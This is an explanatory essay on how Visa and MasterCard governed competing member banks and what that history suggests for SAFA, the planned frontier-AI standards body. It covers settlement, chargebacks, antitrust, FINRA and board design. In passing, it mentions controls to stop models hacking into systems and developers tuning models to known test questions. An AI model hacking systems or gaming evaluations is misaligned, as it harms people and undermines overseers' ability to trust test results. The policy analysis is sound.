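# What member-governed payment networks suggest about an industry body for frontier AI

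## How a member-governed payment network works

A member-governed payment network is a payment system that competing banks own or control together and that each uses to serve its own customers. Visa and MasterCard ran on this model from the late 1960s until the 2000s. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete to build the most capable AI models, began working on a common standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They have to work out how companies competing for the same customers can write rules that bind them all and hold each other to those rules, a problem the banks had decades to work on.

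### A $100 sale

Most Visa and MasterCard payments involve two banks: the issuer, which gives the cardholder the card, and the acquirer, which signs up the merchant and collects its card payments. Many banks do both jobs, so a bank can be the issuer in one sale and the acquirer in the next. The network leaves both jobs to the banks. Its central staff maintain the rules, run the computers that connect the banks and promote the brand, according to Stearns's history of Visa, *Think of it as Money* (2007).

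When a customer pays $100 by card, the merchant sends the details to its acquirer, which passes them to the network, which passes them to the issuer. If the cardholder has enough credit left, the issuer sends its approval back along the same route. When the money moves later, the issuer keeps $1.40 and pays the acquirer $98.60, and the acquirer keeps $0.60 and pays the merchant $98. The Second Circuit (2003), the federal appeals court that covers New York, gave these figures as typical at the time in an antitrust case against both networks. The $1.40 is called the interchange fee, and the full $2 that the merchant gives up is called the merchant discount.

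American Express handled the whole sale itself. It issued the card, dealt directly with the merchant and usually kept 2.73 percent of the sale, and it could decide when to approve a sale, when to pay the merchant and who would bear the loss if the sale went bad. In a Visa sale, those decisions fall to two banks that may be competitors, and at nearly every step a choice that saves one bank money costs the other money.

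### Why two banks need one rule

The conflicts were easiest to see when the work was still manual. Stearns reconstructs a 1968 purchase on a BankAmericard, the Bank of America card that other banks issued under licence and that later became Visa. Below a "floor limit", typically $50 for an ordinary card in a general store, the merchant could complete the sale alone. Above it, the merchant had to telephone the acquirer. The acquirer's operator could not see another bank's records, so he or she had to telephone or telex the issuer, where a second operator checked printed lists of stolen cards and account balances. The average wait was five to twenty minutes, according to sources from the period.

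The issuer would have liked a check on every sale, since it stood to lose the money, but checks kept the merchant's customers waiting. Some merchants wrote down an old authorization code instead of calling, and thieves learned the floor limits and made many purchases just under them to avoid a check. An acquirer free to choose its own limits would have had good reason to set them high, because this would please its merchants while issuers elsewhere bore the losses.

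Authorization also decided who paid for fraud. A merchant that followed the rules was paid even if the card was stolen, and the issuer took the loss. A merchant that skipped a required authorization call took the risk itself. When a check was bad, the issuing bank returned it and the merchant took the loss. The promise of payment is a large part of why a shop will accept a stranger's card from a bank it has never heard of, and it is worth little unless every issuer honours it. Keeping that promise was also expensive. Federal Reserve studies put total losses on bank cards at $12 million in 1967 and $115.5 million in 1970, though estimates from those years vary widely and the totals include more than fraud.

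Settlement, the transfer of money between the banks, went wrong for a different reason. In 1968 the acquirer collected its money from the issuer through the ordinary check system and mailed the paper sales slips separately. It was often paid before the slips reached the issuer, so it had little reason to hurry with paperwork that only the issuer needed. Without the slips, the issuer could not bill its cardholders or notice a run of small frauds. Every bank was an acquirer in some transactions and an issuer in others, so banks retaliated by delaying their own slips. Chuck Russell, later Visa's chief executive, remembered seeing a warehouse-sized room full of slips that a bank could not settle. No bank could have solved the problem alone, because mailing its slips promptly helped its competitors and it gained nothing unless they did the same.

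Card networks later used a timetable and a central calculation to settle payments between banks. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013) describes how MasterCard gave merchants and acquirers fixed periods for submitting their records, and obliged issuers to honour any transaction that arrived in time. The network then added up what each bank owed and was owed, and moved only the difference. Suppose a bank's cardholders have spent $10 million with other banks' merchants, while its own merchants have taken $7 million on other banks' cards. The bank sends in $3 million, before fees, instead of settling separately with thousands of other banks.

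Some sales lead to disputes, for example because the goods never came or the merchant charged the card twice. If the issuer believes its cardholder's complaint, it sends a "chargeback" through the network, which takes the money back from the acquirer. The acquirer has a set number of days to investigate, and can accept the loss or resubmit the charge with its own evidence. If the two banks still disagree, the network arbitrates, for a fee that discourages weak cases. Herbst-Murphy cites a processing company's estimate that chargebacks were about half of one percent of US card volume in 2008, or $15 billion. Very few reached arbitration at Visa, perhaps a dozen a week according to the people Stearns interviewed.

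Some of those cases depended on what a rule meant. Visa required merchants to compare the signature on the sales slip with the one on the card but did not define a match, so issuers and acquirers disagreed about whether signatures matched. After deciding such cases one at a time, Visa changed the rule so that only the name had to match, not the handwriting. The new test gave less protection against forgery, but opposing banks could apply it and get the same answer. Redrafting rules could not fix other weaknesses in the process. Small banks sometimes paid doubtful chargebacks from intimidating issuers because they could not afford to investigate the claims.

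### What one member's failure costs the others

Around 2003, Visa U.S.A. had about 14,000 member banks and MasterCard about 20,000, and many banks belonged to both. Neither network capped its membership. No acquirer could check the finances of thousands of possible issuers before letting a merchant take a card, so the network guaranteed every issuer's payments.

Several days could pass between a sale and its settlement. If an issuer collapsed in that time, the acquirer was left with a claim on a failed bank. MasterCard guaranteed payments between its principal members, with no limit in time or amount, according to its financial report for the third quarter of 2003. It estimated its exposure by multiplying average daily card charges by the number of days to settle, then subtracting $1.44 billion in collateral, which left about $9.3 billion. MasterCard also had a $1.2 billion credit line for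 settlement failures, from lenders that were members or affiliates of members. Its board could also approve an assessment that made the surviving members pay.

MasterCard's rules guaranteed payments between members, which protected merchants through their acquirers when an issuer failed. If an acquirer failed, MasterCard had no contractual duty to pay the merchants, although it held extra collateral in case it chose to pay them to protect its brand. The guarantee was therefore narrower than it can sound in the Second Circuit's description of the two networks' surpluses as security for paying merchants when a member bank defaulted. Losses can also start with a merchant. If an airline fails after selling tickets, cardholders are entitled to refunds, which the acquirer has to fund.

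This shared exposure gave each bank a financial interest in how carefully the others ran their business. MasterCard set risk standards and could demand collateral from members that didn't meet them. In September 2003, about $519 million of its uncollateralized exposure came from members that did not meet the standards or were under review, and three members accounted for $299 million of that. Actual losses were small. Herbst-Murphy reports that issuers had occasionally failed to cover their settlement and MasterCard had paid the acquirers, but that by 2013 MasterCard had never needed to spread the cost of a failure across the other banks.

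It is hard to say how much of that record is due to the networks' own rules, because in the United States both networks admitted only banks and other chartered financial institutions, which government examiners already inspected for soundness. A standards body for AI developers would start without that support. Its members would also lack the daily balances between banks that meant one bank's failure could cost the others money. The body would have to create a comparable stake by contract, or rely on the damage that one company's accident does to the reputation of the rest.

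### Four kinds of rule-making body

A payment network is a consortium, a joint enterprise of separate companies. Three other kinds of body also make rules for an industry, and people often call the rules from all four "standards". The four kinds of body differ in who writes the rules, whom the rules bind and who punishes a breach.

| Body | Who writes the rules | Whom the rules bind | Who punishes |
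|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The member companies, usually through a board | Members, by contract | The consortium, with the penalties in its contracts |
| Technical standards body | Committees of experts and companies | Nobody, until a contract or a law requires the standard | Usually nobody; buyers may refuse a product that does not conform |
| Self-regulatory organization | A private body for the industry | Firms that join, or that the law obliges to join | The body itself, sometimes subject to a government agency |
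| Government regulator | An agency, under powers from a statute | Everyone the statute covers | The agency and the courts |

The categories overlap, since Visa and MasterCard were owned as consortiums but acted as self-regulators when they policed their members. The best-known American self-regulatory organization, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that can overturn its penalties. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, names FINRA as the reported model for the AI developers' body. However, the three companies plan to proceed without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

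Government never left card payments entirely to the banks. When issuers competed by mailing out unsolicited cards, Congress banned the practice and had the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators enforce the ban. Federal Reserve History's *Electronic Point-of-Sale Payments* (2024) recounts that in 1973 groups of banks in Ohio and Atlanta asked the Federal Reserve to operate a system for relaying card messages between banks. Smaller banks tended to like the idea because they feared that private networks would push them aside. Large banks, the card networks and the Justice Department opposed it, and in 1977 a national commission recommended against it. The Atlanta banks had also considered a joint venture of their own, and worried about antitrust law.

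### Antitrust law and agreements between competitors

They worried about Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US statute that prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would outlaw much ordinary business, since almost any contract restrains somebody. For more than a century, courts have read it as banning only unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements are unreasonable per se, so courts condemn them without examining their effects or possible benefits. The standard example is price fixing, and another is competitors dividing up a market. Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the rule of reason. Under the Second Circuit's test, the government must first show that the defendants have market power, the ability to control prices or exclude competition, in a particular market, and that their conduct substantially harmed competition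 there, for instance through higher prices or lower quality. The defendants must then offer a justification that itself serves competition. If they do, the government must prove that the restraint is not reasonably necessary for that purpose, or that a less restrictive rule would achieve it. Often the case depends on whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

Member governance makes a network's rules more vulnerable under this law. American Express acts as a single company when it decides how to run its card business. Visa and MasterCard were, in the Second Circuit's phrase, "consortiums of competitors", so a rule that restricted their members was an agreement among thousands of banks about how they would compete. Not every such rule is suspect. A deadline for submitting sales records restrains very little and the system cannot work without one, whereas a rule setting what each acquirer charges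 its merchants would look like price fixing. The interchange fee, which competing banks set jointly through their network, was much harder to classify, and merchants and networks have fought over it in court for decades.

We can therefore compare the payment cases on four tasks: writing rules, settling conflicts among members, surviving antitrust scrutiny and enforcing compliance. Success at one can make another harder. A penalty large enough to change a big bank's behaviour gives that bank a reason to sue, and a rule loose enough for everyone to accept, such as Visa's rule on signatures, produces disputes later. The BankAmericard licences of the 1960s failed at enforcement because they included no fines and no procedure for grievances between banks. Bank of America could only punish a bank by revoking its licence, and it was unlikely to do that to banks that dominated their local markets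 and kept large deposits with it.

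## The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic provisionally call their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The three companies first wanted a body under federal oversight, but turned to one without it after a draft White House order stalled. By early December 2026 there was no public report of a launch, a charter, a list of members or a chief executive. Like the BankAmericard licences, the plan has no known scale of penalties.

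### The Frontier Model Forum and the first proposal

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already had an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023 to work on safety and common standards for the most capable models. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. By April 2026 every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it, but no law required developers to join and no government agency oversaw it.

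In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Mark Thomas (2026) argued in April that a voluntary group could not fix the main problem, competition. A developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers, and it may then lose the investors who would have funded its next model. Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, pointed to Anthropic, which had dropped a safety guarantee for new models and explained that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead. OpenAI had shortened its testing before release. Thomas proposed that Congress create a supervising agency, turn the Forum into a self-regulatory organization under it, and require every developer above a certain size to join.

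### How FINRA works

Thomas took FINRA as his model. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has governed the markets through bodies of this kind since 1934. A brokerage firm has to join FINRA before it can trade securities. More than 3,000 firms belong, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

The SEC decides whether FINRA's rules stand. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A complete rewrite of a rule first needs public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate suspected violations, and its penalties range from fines to a permanent ban from the business. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who may have no material business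 relationship with a member firm, and 10 from the industry.

Critics doubt that all this makes FINRA strict. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, who said that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. FINRA had a statute, compulsory membership and a public majority on its board throughout, so an AI body that acquired all three could still be lenient.

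A FINRA-like regulator also faces a legal objection. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that FINRA is itself unconstitutional. American courts limit the government's power to delegate lawmaking to private bodies, which is partly why Thomas gives the supervising agency the last word on rules and penalties. The objection would mostly not apply to SAFA as now planned, because its rules would not have the force of law.

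### Google, Hassabis and the Treasury plan

Google took up the idea in June with *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, under a federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on its board. A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Google suggested a provisional threshold of 10^26 floating point operations (arithmetic steps) in training, until experts could replace it with a test of how much a model helps with cyberattacks or with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

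Under a FARO, each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an outside auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Auditors would judge the models themselves only after the FARO had adopted technical standards for them. Until then, a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

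On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a version under his own name, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that developers start by voluntarily submitting their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would choose the benchmarks that defined a frontier model and update its tests perhaps every quarter. It would eventually write secret tests of its own, so that developers could not tune their models to the questions. It might also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis wanted a board with a majority of independent members and hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis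 Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The government was improvising at the time. In June it had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had made significant changes at officials' request before releasing a model. Both companies called the intervention excessive. Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the version of the report in Claims Journal (2026), White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet reviewed it. Financial firms, which feared AI-assisted hacking, would have helped the developers set the standards. It was unclear what tests the regulator would require, who would fund it, and how far the SEC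 would oversee AI companies.

### The stalled order and the September plan

White House officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support within the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the report in The Information, attributes it to public opposition from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang. Both may be right, since their opposition could have weakened support for the order within the administration. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would go further.

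OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Google and Anthropic, and The Information reported their plan for a standards body, SAFA, on September 24. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would certify outside auditors, whose access and independence raise separate questions. It would turn developers' separate safety promises into specific common practices.

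The working group has not decided whether SAFA should run its own tests or leave them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests some frontier models. Some members think CAISI has too few resources and want to supplement its tests with others. The membership rules are also unsettled. Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

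The companies were also still looking for people to run the standards body. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the three companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. 李 lists him among several candidates for senior posts, along with former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, and adds that the group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

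At the end of September Trump met the companies' chief executives, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes four points that centre on internal controls and independent audits. The signatories agree to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give staff enough authority to prevent models from hacking into systems. At each company, a board committee independent of management is to review reports on these controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as in many ways a positive step, but noted that it left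 other questions unanswered.

The commitment covers more companies than the SAFA plan, including Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed new rules. It probably covers more because it demands so little. It could still give SAFA a starting point, since six companies have now accepted outside audits in principle and somebody has to decide what a competent audit is.

### What SAFA would lack without a supervisor

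| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Undecided; no law requires it |
| Funding | Industry fees | Not announced |
| Approval of rules | The SEC can reject or change them | No outside approval |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, permanent bans | Not announced |
| Appeals | FINRA, then the SEC, then federal court | Not announced |
| Board | 12 public governors, 10 from industry | Undecided |

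SAFA's founders could copy some of FINRA's features without government help. They could charge fees, give outsiders a majority on the board and set up an independent appeals panel. They could not require competitors to join, and their rules would not have the force of law. They would also lack a statute like the one that lets brokerage firms agree on standards through FINRA without breaking antitrust law. People disagree about whether AI developers need an antitrust waiver to do the same.

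Voluntary membership matters more for SAFA than it did for the card networks. No agency approved each of Visa's rules, but a bank had to accept them to issue Visa cards, which were worth having. A developer can sell its models without joining SAFA. Unless large customers or governments start asking for SAFA's approval, a member that finds a rule too expensive can leave and lose little except its reputation.

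A supervisor also gives an industry body a reason to keep working. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, a fuller plan published on July 30, Thomas (2026) argues that a self-regulatory organization left alone will serve its members best by writing one acceptable set of rules and then stopping. The threat that the government will write the next set keeps it working. SAFA's founders face a weak form of that threat. The White House has left open the possibility of acting later, but Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked.

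### Thomas's design

Thomas would make membership compulsory for any company with a model trained with 10^26 or more operations, a level that only a handful of models on the market had reached. He accepts that this measures the size of the training run, not the model's danger. The supervising agency would update the figure and eventually replace it with a test of capability. It could also designate individual companies, to catch any that had arranged their business to stay below the threshold. Thomas would not let members set the threshold, because it determines who bears the costs and who votes on the rules, and existing members would be tempted to set it in their own favour.

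Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but would get no vote or board seat. Thomas's reasons are that their staff could not get the security clearances needed for some cyber and biological tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules.

In April Thomas proposed giving every member company a seat on the board. By July he preferred to have the members elect a smaller number of industry governors, so that no company would be guaranteed a seat it could use to push rules that mainly hurt its competitors. Independent governors would outnumber the industry governors by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones, and the supervising agency could veto the choice. Terms would be staggered and last more than four years, and only the board could remove a governor. Thomas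 relies on the board for independence because the president can now dismiss the heads of supposedly independent agencies at will.

Thomas's rulemaking process combines powers from two existing systems. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity grid's industry body to propose a standard on a given matter, but can do little if the proposal is poor. The SEC can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises. Thomas's agency could do both. It could request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the proposal was late or inadequate. Every new rule would need the agency's approval, but the law would limit its edits to listed subjects and let the courts settle disputes.

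A body with perhaps a dozen rich and influential members is easier to capture than one with 3,000. Thomas tries to limit the members' influence through the budget as well. Companies that provide computing power would pay a charge to fund the body and pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its share. He also separates the staff who inspect developers from those who design the tests.

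Almost all of this would require an act of Congress. Thomas suggests a first step that the president could take without Congress. A voluntary body could write testing guidelines, CAISI could approve them, and federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that followed them. SAFA's members would then lose a market by leaving, much as Visa's members would have.

### Who should have the last word

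The chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all argued for some public authority over frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the institutions on which they based their proposals. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind chose FINRA. Dario Amodei of Anthropic chose the Federal Aviation Administration, and wants a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. Sam Altman of OpenAI chose the International Atomic Energy Agency, and wants an American-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies.

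The case for Hassabis's version rests on speed and expertise. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, which an industry body could pay but a government agency in practice could not. Hassabis's plan was also politically easier. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of regulation, thought it better than direct government control. But Hassabis set no end date for the voluntary stage, during which a developer could release a model whatever the tests found, whereas under Amodei's plan the agency could stop the release. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said he understood the pragmatic argument for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise timetable for making them compulsory. SAFA has no timetable for compulsory tests and no agency that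 could enforce one.

Zuckerberg and Huang start from a different view of the danger. On September 14 Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and without scientific basis, according to The Straits Times. After signing the Joint Commitment he said that safety and innovation did not conflict, and that developers would build technology to advance both. If he is right about the danger, a review before every release would slow American companies against Chinese competitors and prevent little harm. That argument is persuasive to an administration that has made winning the race with China its priority, but less so on hacking, where the government thought the danger serious enough to restrict models twice in one summer. Zuckerberg described the commitment as a start and said the companies would do more.

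Other critics accept the need for standards but do not want developers to write or pay for them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They do not think a public majority on the board solves this, since public members can develop conflicts of interest. Instead, they would use money from outside the industry to pay for defining what "safe" means, a task that SAFA as planned would leave to the companies the definition applies to. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Developers would also commit for several years at a time to provide funding and access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that they could not quietly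 withdraw either.

Whoever controls the definitions also influences which harms get attention. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes this complaint about the FARO, whose standards would focus on national security and public safety. Nguyen and colleagues expect the public to distrust a body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. But a narrow remit helps a new organization, because companies are more likely to agree on how to test whether a model helps people make bioweapons than on how to measure inequality.

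The objection closest to the card networks' antitrust troubles concerns competitors left outside the body. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he did not dispute the need for guardrails, only who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification requires, but smaller companies would have to hire them. Thomas replies that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so compliance costs add little to the barrier to entry. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups and universities.

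These replies help open-weight developers less. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so holding the developer responsible for later misuse could amount to a ban on releasing the model. Thomas would put most of the burden on the companies that run open-weight models for customers, and have the government keep a register of models it had tested at public expense. Those companies would still have no vote in the industry body. Hassabis would at least give open-source representatives seats on the board.

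How much this matters depends on which models count as frontier. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* supports a federally supervised body for frontier developers alone, provided its members do not control the threshold. Under the reported plan, SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models it assesses, and no agency could overrule it.

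## Visa's founding: how competing banks agreed to binding rules

Bank of America began licensing its BankAmericard to banks in other states in 1966, because the law did not let it open branches there. A licensee paid $25,000 plus a share of its card revenue, and usually had exclusive rights to the card in its territory. By 1968 the system had 254 licensees, six million cardholders and $458.9 million in sales, according to Stearns. It also had rising fraud and rooms full of unprocessed sales slips, and nobody had enough power under the licences to fix either problem.

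### Rules that nobody could change

The licences also had no fines and no clause that let Bank of America change the operating rules. It had to negotiate a new contract with each licensee to add or change a rule, and banks often refused terms that did not suit them.

The rule on interchange fees badly needed changing. Bennett Katz, later Visa's general counsel, called its result "literally chaos". When an acquirer collected a payment from another bank's card, it could send the issuer either the discount it had earned on that sale or its average discount, minus a processing fee in both cases. Merchant discounts ranged from zero to 8 percent and averaged 3.5 percent, and an issuer had no practical way to check another bank's reported average. An acquirer that averaged 3.5 percent could report 2 percent and keep an extra $1.50 on every $100 sale. Even honest reporting could leave the issuer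 with almost nothing, because acquirers charged very low discounts to merchants that kept large deposits with them. The issuer still had to finance the purchase and bear the loss if the cardholder never paid.

Licensees doubted that Bank of America would write a fairer rule. The bank owned the card's name, and if the law ever let it open branches in their states, it could revoke their licences and take over the business they had built.

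In October 1968 Bank of America's licensing subsidiary called the licensees to a meeting in Columbus, Ohio, but did not send its most senior officers. By the second day the meeting had turned into an angry argument, and the subsidiary's representatives proposed a small committee to study the worst problems. They picked Dee Hock, who managed the card center of a Seattle bank, as one of its members. Hock persuaded the representatives to let all the licensees examine all the problems instead. They had little reason to refuse, since his plan did not commit Bank of America to any policy and they could not stop the licensees from meeting on their own.

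Hock divided the country into eight regions, each with its own committees on operations, marketing, credit and computer systems. After two rounds of meetings, he concluded that repairing the licences would not be enough. He later wrote that the committees had found losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars, when everyone had expected tens of millions. His figure may be too high, since it exceeds the Federal Reserve's total for all bank cards in 1970. But the journalist Joseph Nocera claimed that New York banks alone lost more than $250 million in the late 1960s, and banks had reasons to hide their losses.

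### What Bank of America gave up

Hock and three other licensee representatives spent a week at a hotel in Sausalito planning a company that the banks would own together. Ken Larkin, the Bank of America executive in charge of the card, was not encouraging, and the bank at first resisted giving up any control.

Bank of America's bargaining position was weak because its licensees could build their own system or move to Interbank, the rival association that later became MasterCard. By April 1970, 7,810 of the country's nearly 14,200 commercial banks had joined one network or the other, and each network claimed 450,000 merchants, according to Financial History (2024). A bank that left BankAmericard could therefore join a comparable network. Hock also argued that Bank of America would earn far more in the long run as a member of a system that worked.

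Bank of America gave up control of the American licensees. By Hock's account, it also gave up the trademark and a royalty of at least 0.25% of every licensee's revenues. In return, it got five special seats on the new company's board, and the number fell by one each year until only Larkin remained. It kept control of the foreign licences but otherwise became a member like the rest.

The new company, National BankAmericard Inc., was formed in 1970, and every licensee agreed to join within 90 days of Hock starting to organize it. It had members instead of shareholders, partly because the law allowed banks to own stock only in a closely regulated type of service company. Members could not sell or transfer their membership, so no bank could gain control by buying out the others. This arrangement lasted until the company, by then called Visa, decided to sell shares to the public in the 2000s.

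### The constitution

The board set the qualifications for membership and had to admit any organization that met them, but only Class A members, the banks that issued cards, were full owners. Class B members signed up merchants under the sponsorship of a Class A bank. By 1973 there were 250 Class A members and 4,410 Class B members, so about 5 percent of the participating banks were full owners.

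A bank's fees and votes both depended on its card volume. This gave each bank some reason to report its sales honestly, since exaggerating them to gain votes would also raise its fees. From late 1970 every member had to file a quarterly certificate of its sales, accounts and losses. The company's staff used the figures to show each bank how its card business compared with other banks', and Hock used them at board meetings to press directors whose banks were doing badly.

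Each of the eight regions had one director on the board. The whole membership elected five more, and the smallest banks elected one. Any bank with more than 15 percent of the sales volume could appoint its own director, a threshold the network later cut to 5 percent. Hock, as president, had a seat but could not chair the board. No bank could have more than one director, except Bank of America during the first few years.

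Changing the bylaws, which contained these arrangements, required approval from 80 percent of the board. By the 2000s, the network reserved its highest voting thresholds for other decisions. When Visa U.S.A. (2007) restated its bylaws to become a shareholder-owned company, a simple majority of the board could amend most of them, but a merger or a new line of business required 75 percent. The board could admit a member by majority vote but needed two-thirds to expel one. Changing who was eligible to join required two-thirds of the votes held by a specified group of members.

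The operating rules were, by design, much easier to change. Chuck Russell, Hock's deputy and successor, said that the first set was almost a word-for-word copy of Interbank's. The company's staff then took proposed changes to advisory groups of card-center managers, who could show early on which ideas would be contentious. Committees of directors decided what went to the full board, and the operations committee eventually got the power to approve rule changes itself. Other committees had similar powers by the 1990s. The minutes of Visa U.S.A.'s *Meeting of the Product Development and Marketing Committee* (1992) record ten directors and executives amending the rules to cut the price of a telephone authorization service from 80 cents to 50, and approving separate interchange rates for business cards.

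All this worked because each bank had agreed, when it joined, to obey the rules "as they now exist or are hereafter modified". Members could vote on a new rule, at least indirectly, but had no right to refuse it. For example, Worthen Bank of Little Rock, Arkansas, became a Class A member in May 1970 and applied to join Interbank that November, when no bylaw prevented it. In September 1971 National BankAmericard adopted a bylaw that prohibited this, and Worthen sued. Judge Miller (1972), in *Worthen Bank & Trust Co. v. National BankAmericard Inc*, quotes another bylaw adopted the same day, which barred members from passing the network's confidential documents, ideas or data to outsiders without its written consent.

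The members still decided most of what their customers noticed. Each bank chose its cardholders, set their interest rates and negotiated discounts with its merchants. The network decided how a card had to look, what a transaction record had to contain and what one bank owed another. In the 1970s its staff went further and tried to write a common accounting program for the members, but the project failed. Stearns thinks the program would have made the banks too alike, because they could not easily have added their own features. He concludes that the network should have kept to the formats and protocols that let different systems work together.

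### A vote with invented numbers

Suppose the network handles $1 billion of sales in a quarter and gives members one vote for every $1 million. These volumes are invented. The largest bank has $300 million in sales and the second largest has $160 million. Forty-eight medium-sized banks together have $440 million, and 150 small banks together have $100 million.

In an election for one of the five general seats, the largest bank has 300 of the 1,000 votes. With the second-largest bank's support it has 460, so it also needs votes from some medium-sized or small banks. If those banks all vote together against the two largest, they win 540 to 460.

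The largest bank has 30 percent of the sales but only 6 percent of the board votes, assuming that each director has one vote. The two leading banks each have more than 15 percent of the volume, so each appoints a director. These two directors, the 14 elected directors and the president make a board of 17. The largest bank's share of the votes would be different if it also had the five temporary seats that Bank of America received, assuming those include the seat it earned by volume.

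| | Largest bank has one seat | Largest bank has five seats |
|---|---|---|
| Elected directors | 14 | 14 |
| Largest bank's directors | 1 | 5 |
| Second bank's director | 1 | 1 |
| President | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 21 |
| Votes needed to change a bylaw | 14 | 17 |
| Votes available if the largest bank objects | 16 | 16 |

With five seats, Bank of America could not pass anything alone, but it could block any change to the constitution. Once it had only four seats on a board of 20, the other directors could supply the 16 votes needed for a change. The exact year it lost this veto depends on details such as whether the president voted. The veto may explain why Bank of America could accept the arrangement, since the other banks could hardly rewrite the agreement against its wishes while the company was new and the risk of unwelcome changes was greatest.

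### Settling disputes between members

National BankAmericard replaced the unenforceable interchange rule with a fixed fee of 1.95 percent for every bank, which removed any reason to argue about averages. Banks settled disputes over single payments through chargebacks, which cost the acquirer a penalty fee on top of the original amount. At first the two banks could send a payment back and forth several times, but Visa later allowed only one round before they had to settle or ask for arbitration.

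In the early years, a committee of middle and senior managers decided arbitration cases. The staff who maintained the operating rules later took over, so they could see which rules caused repeated arguments and propose clearer ones. The operations committee had little reason to object, since disputes slowed the whole system. One revised rule ended the disagreements over what counted as a matching signature. The merchant or its acquirer took the loss if a thief signed a different name from the one on the card, and the issuer took it if the thief signed the right name in the wrong handwriting.

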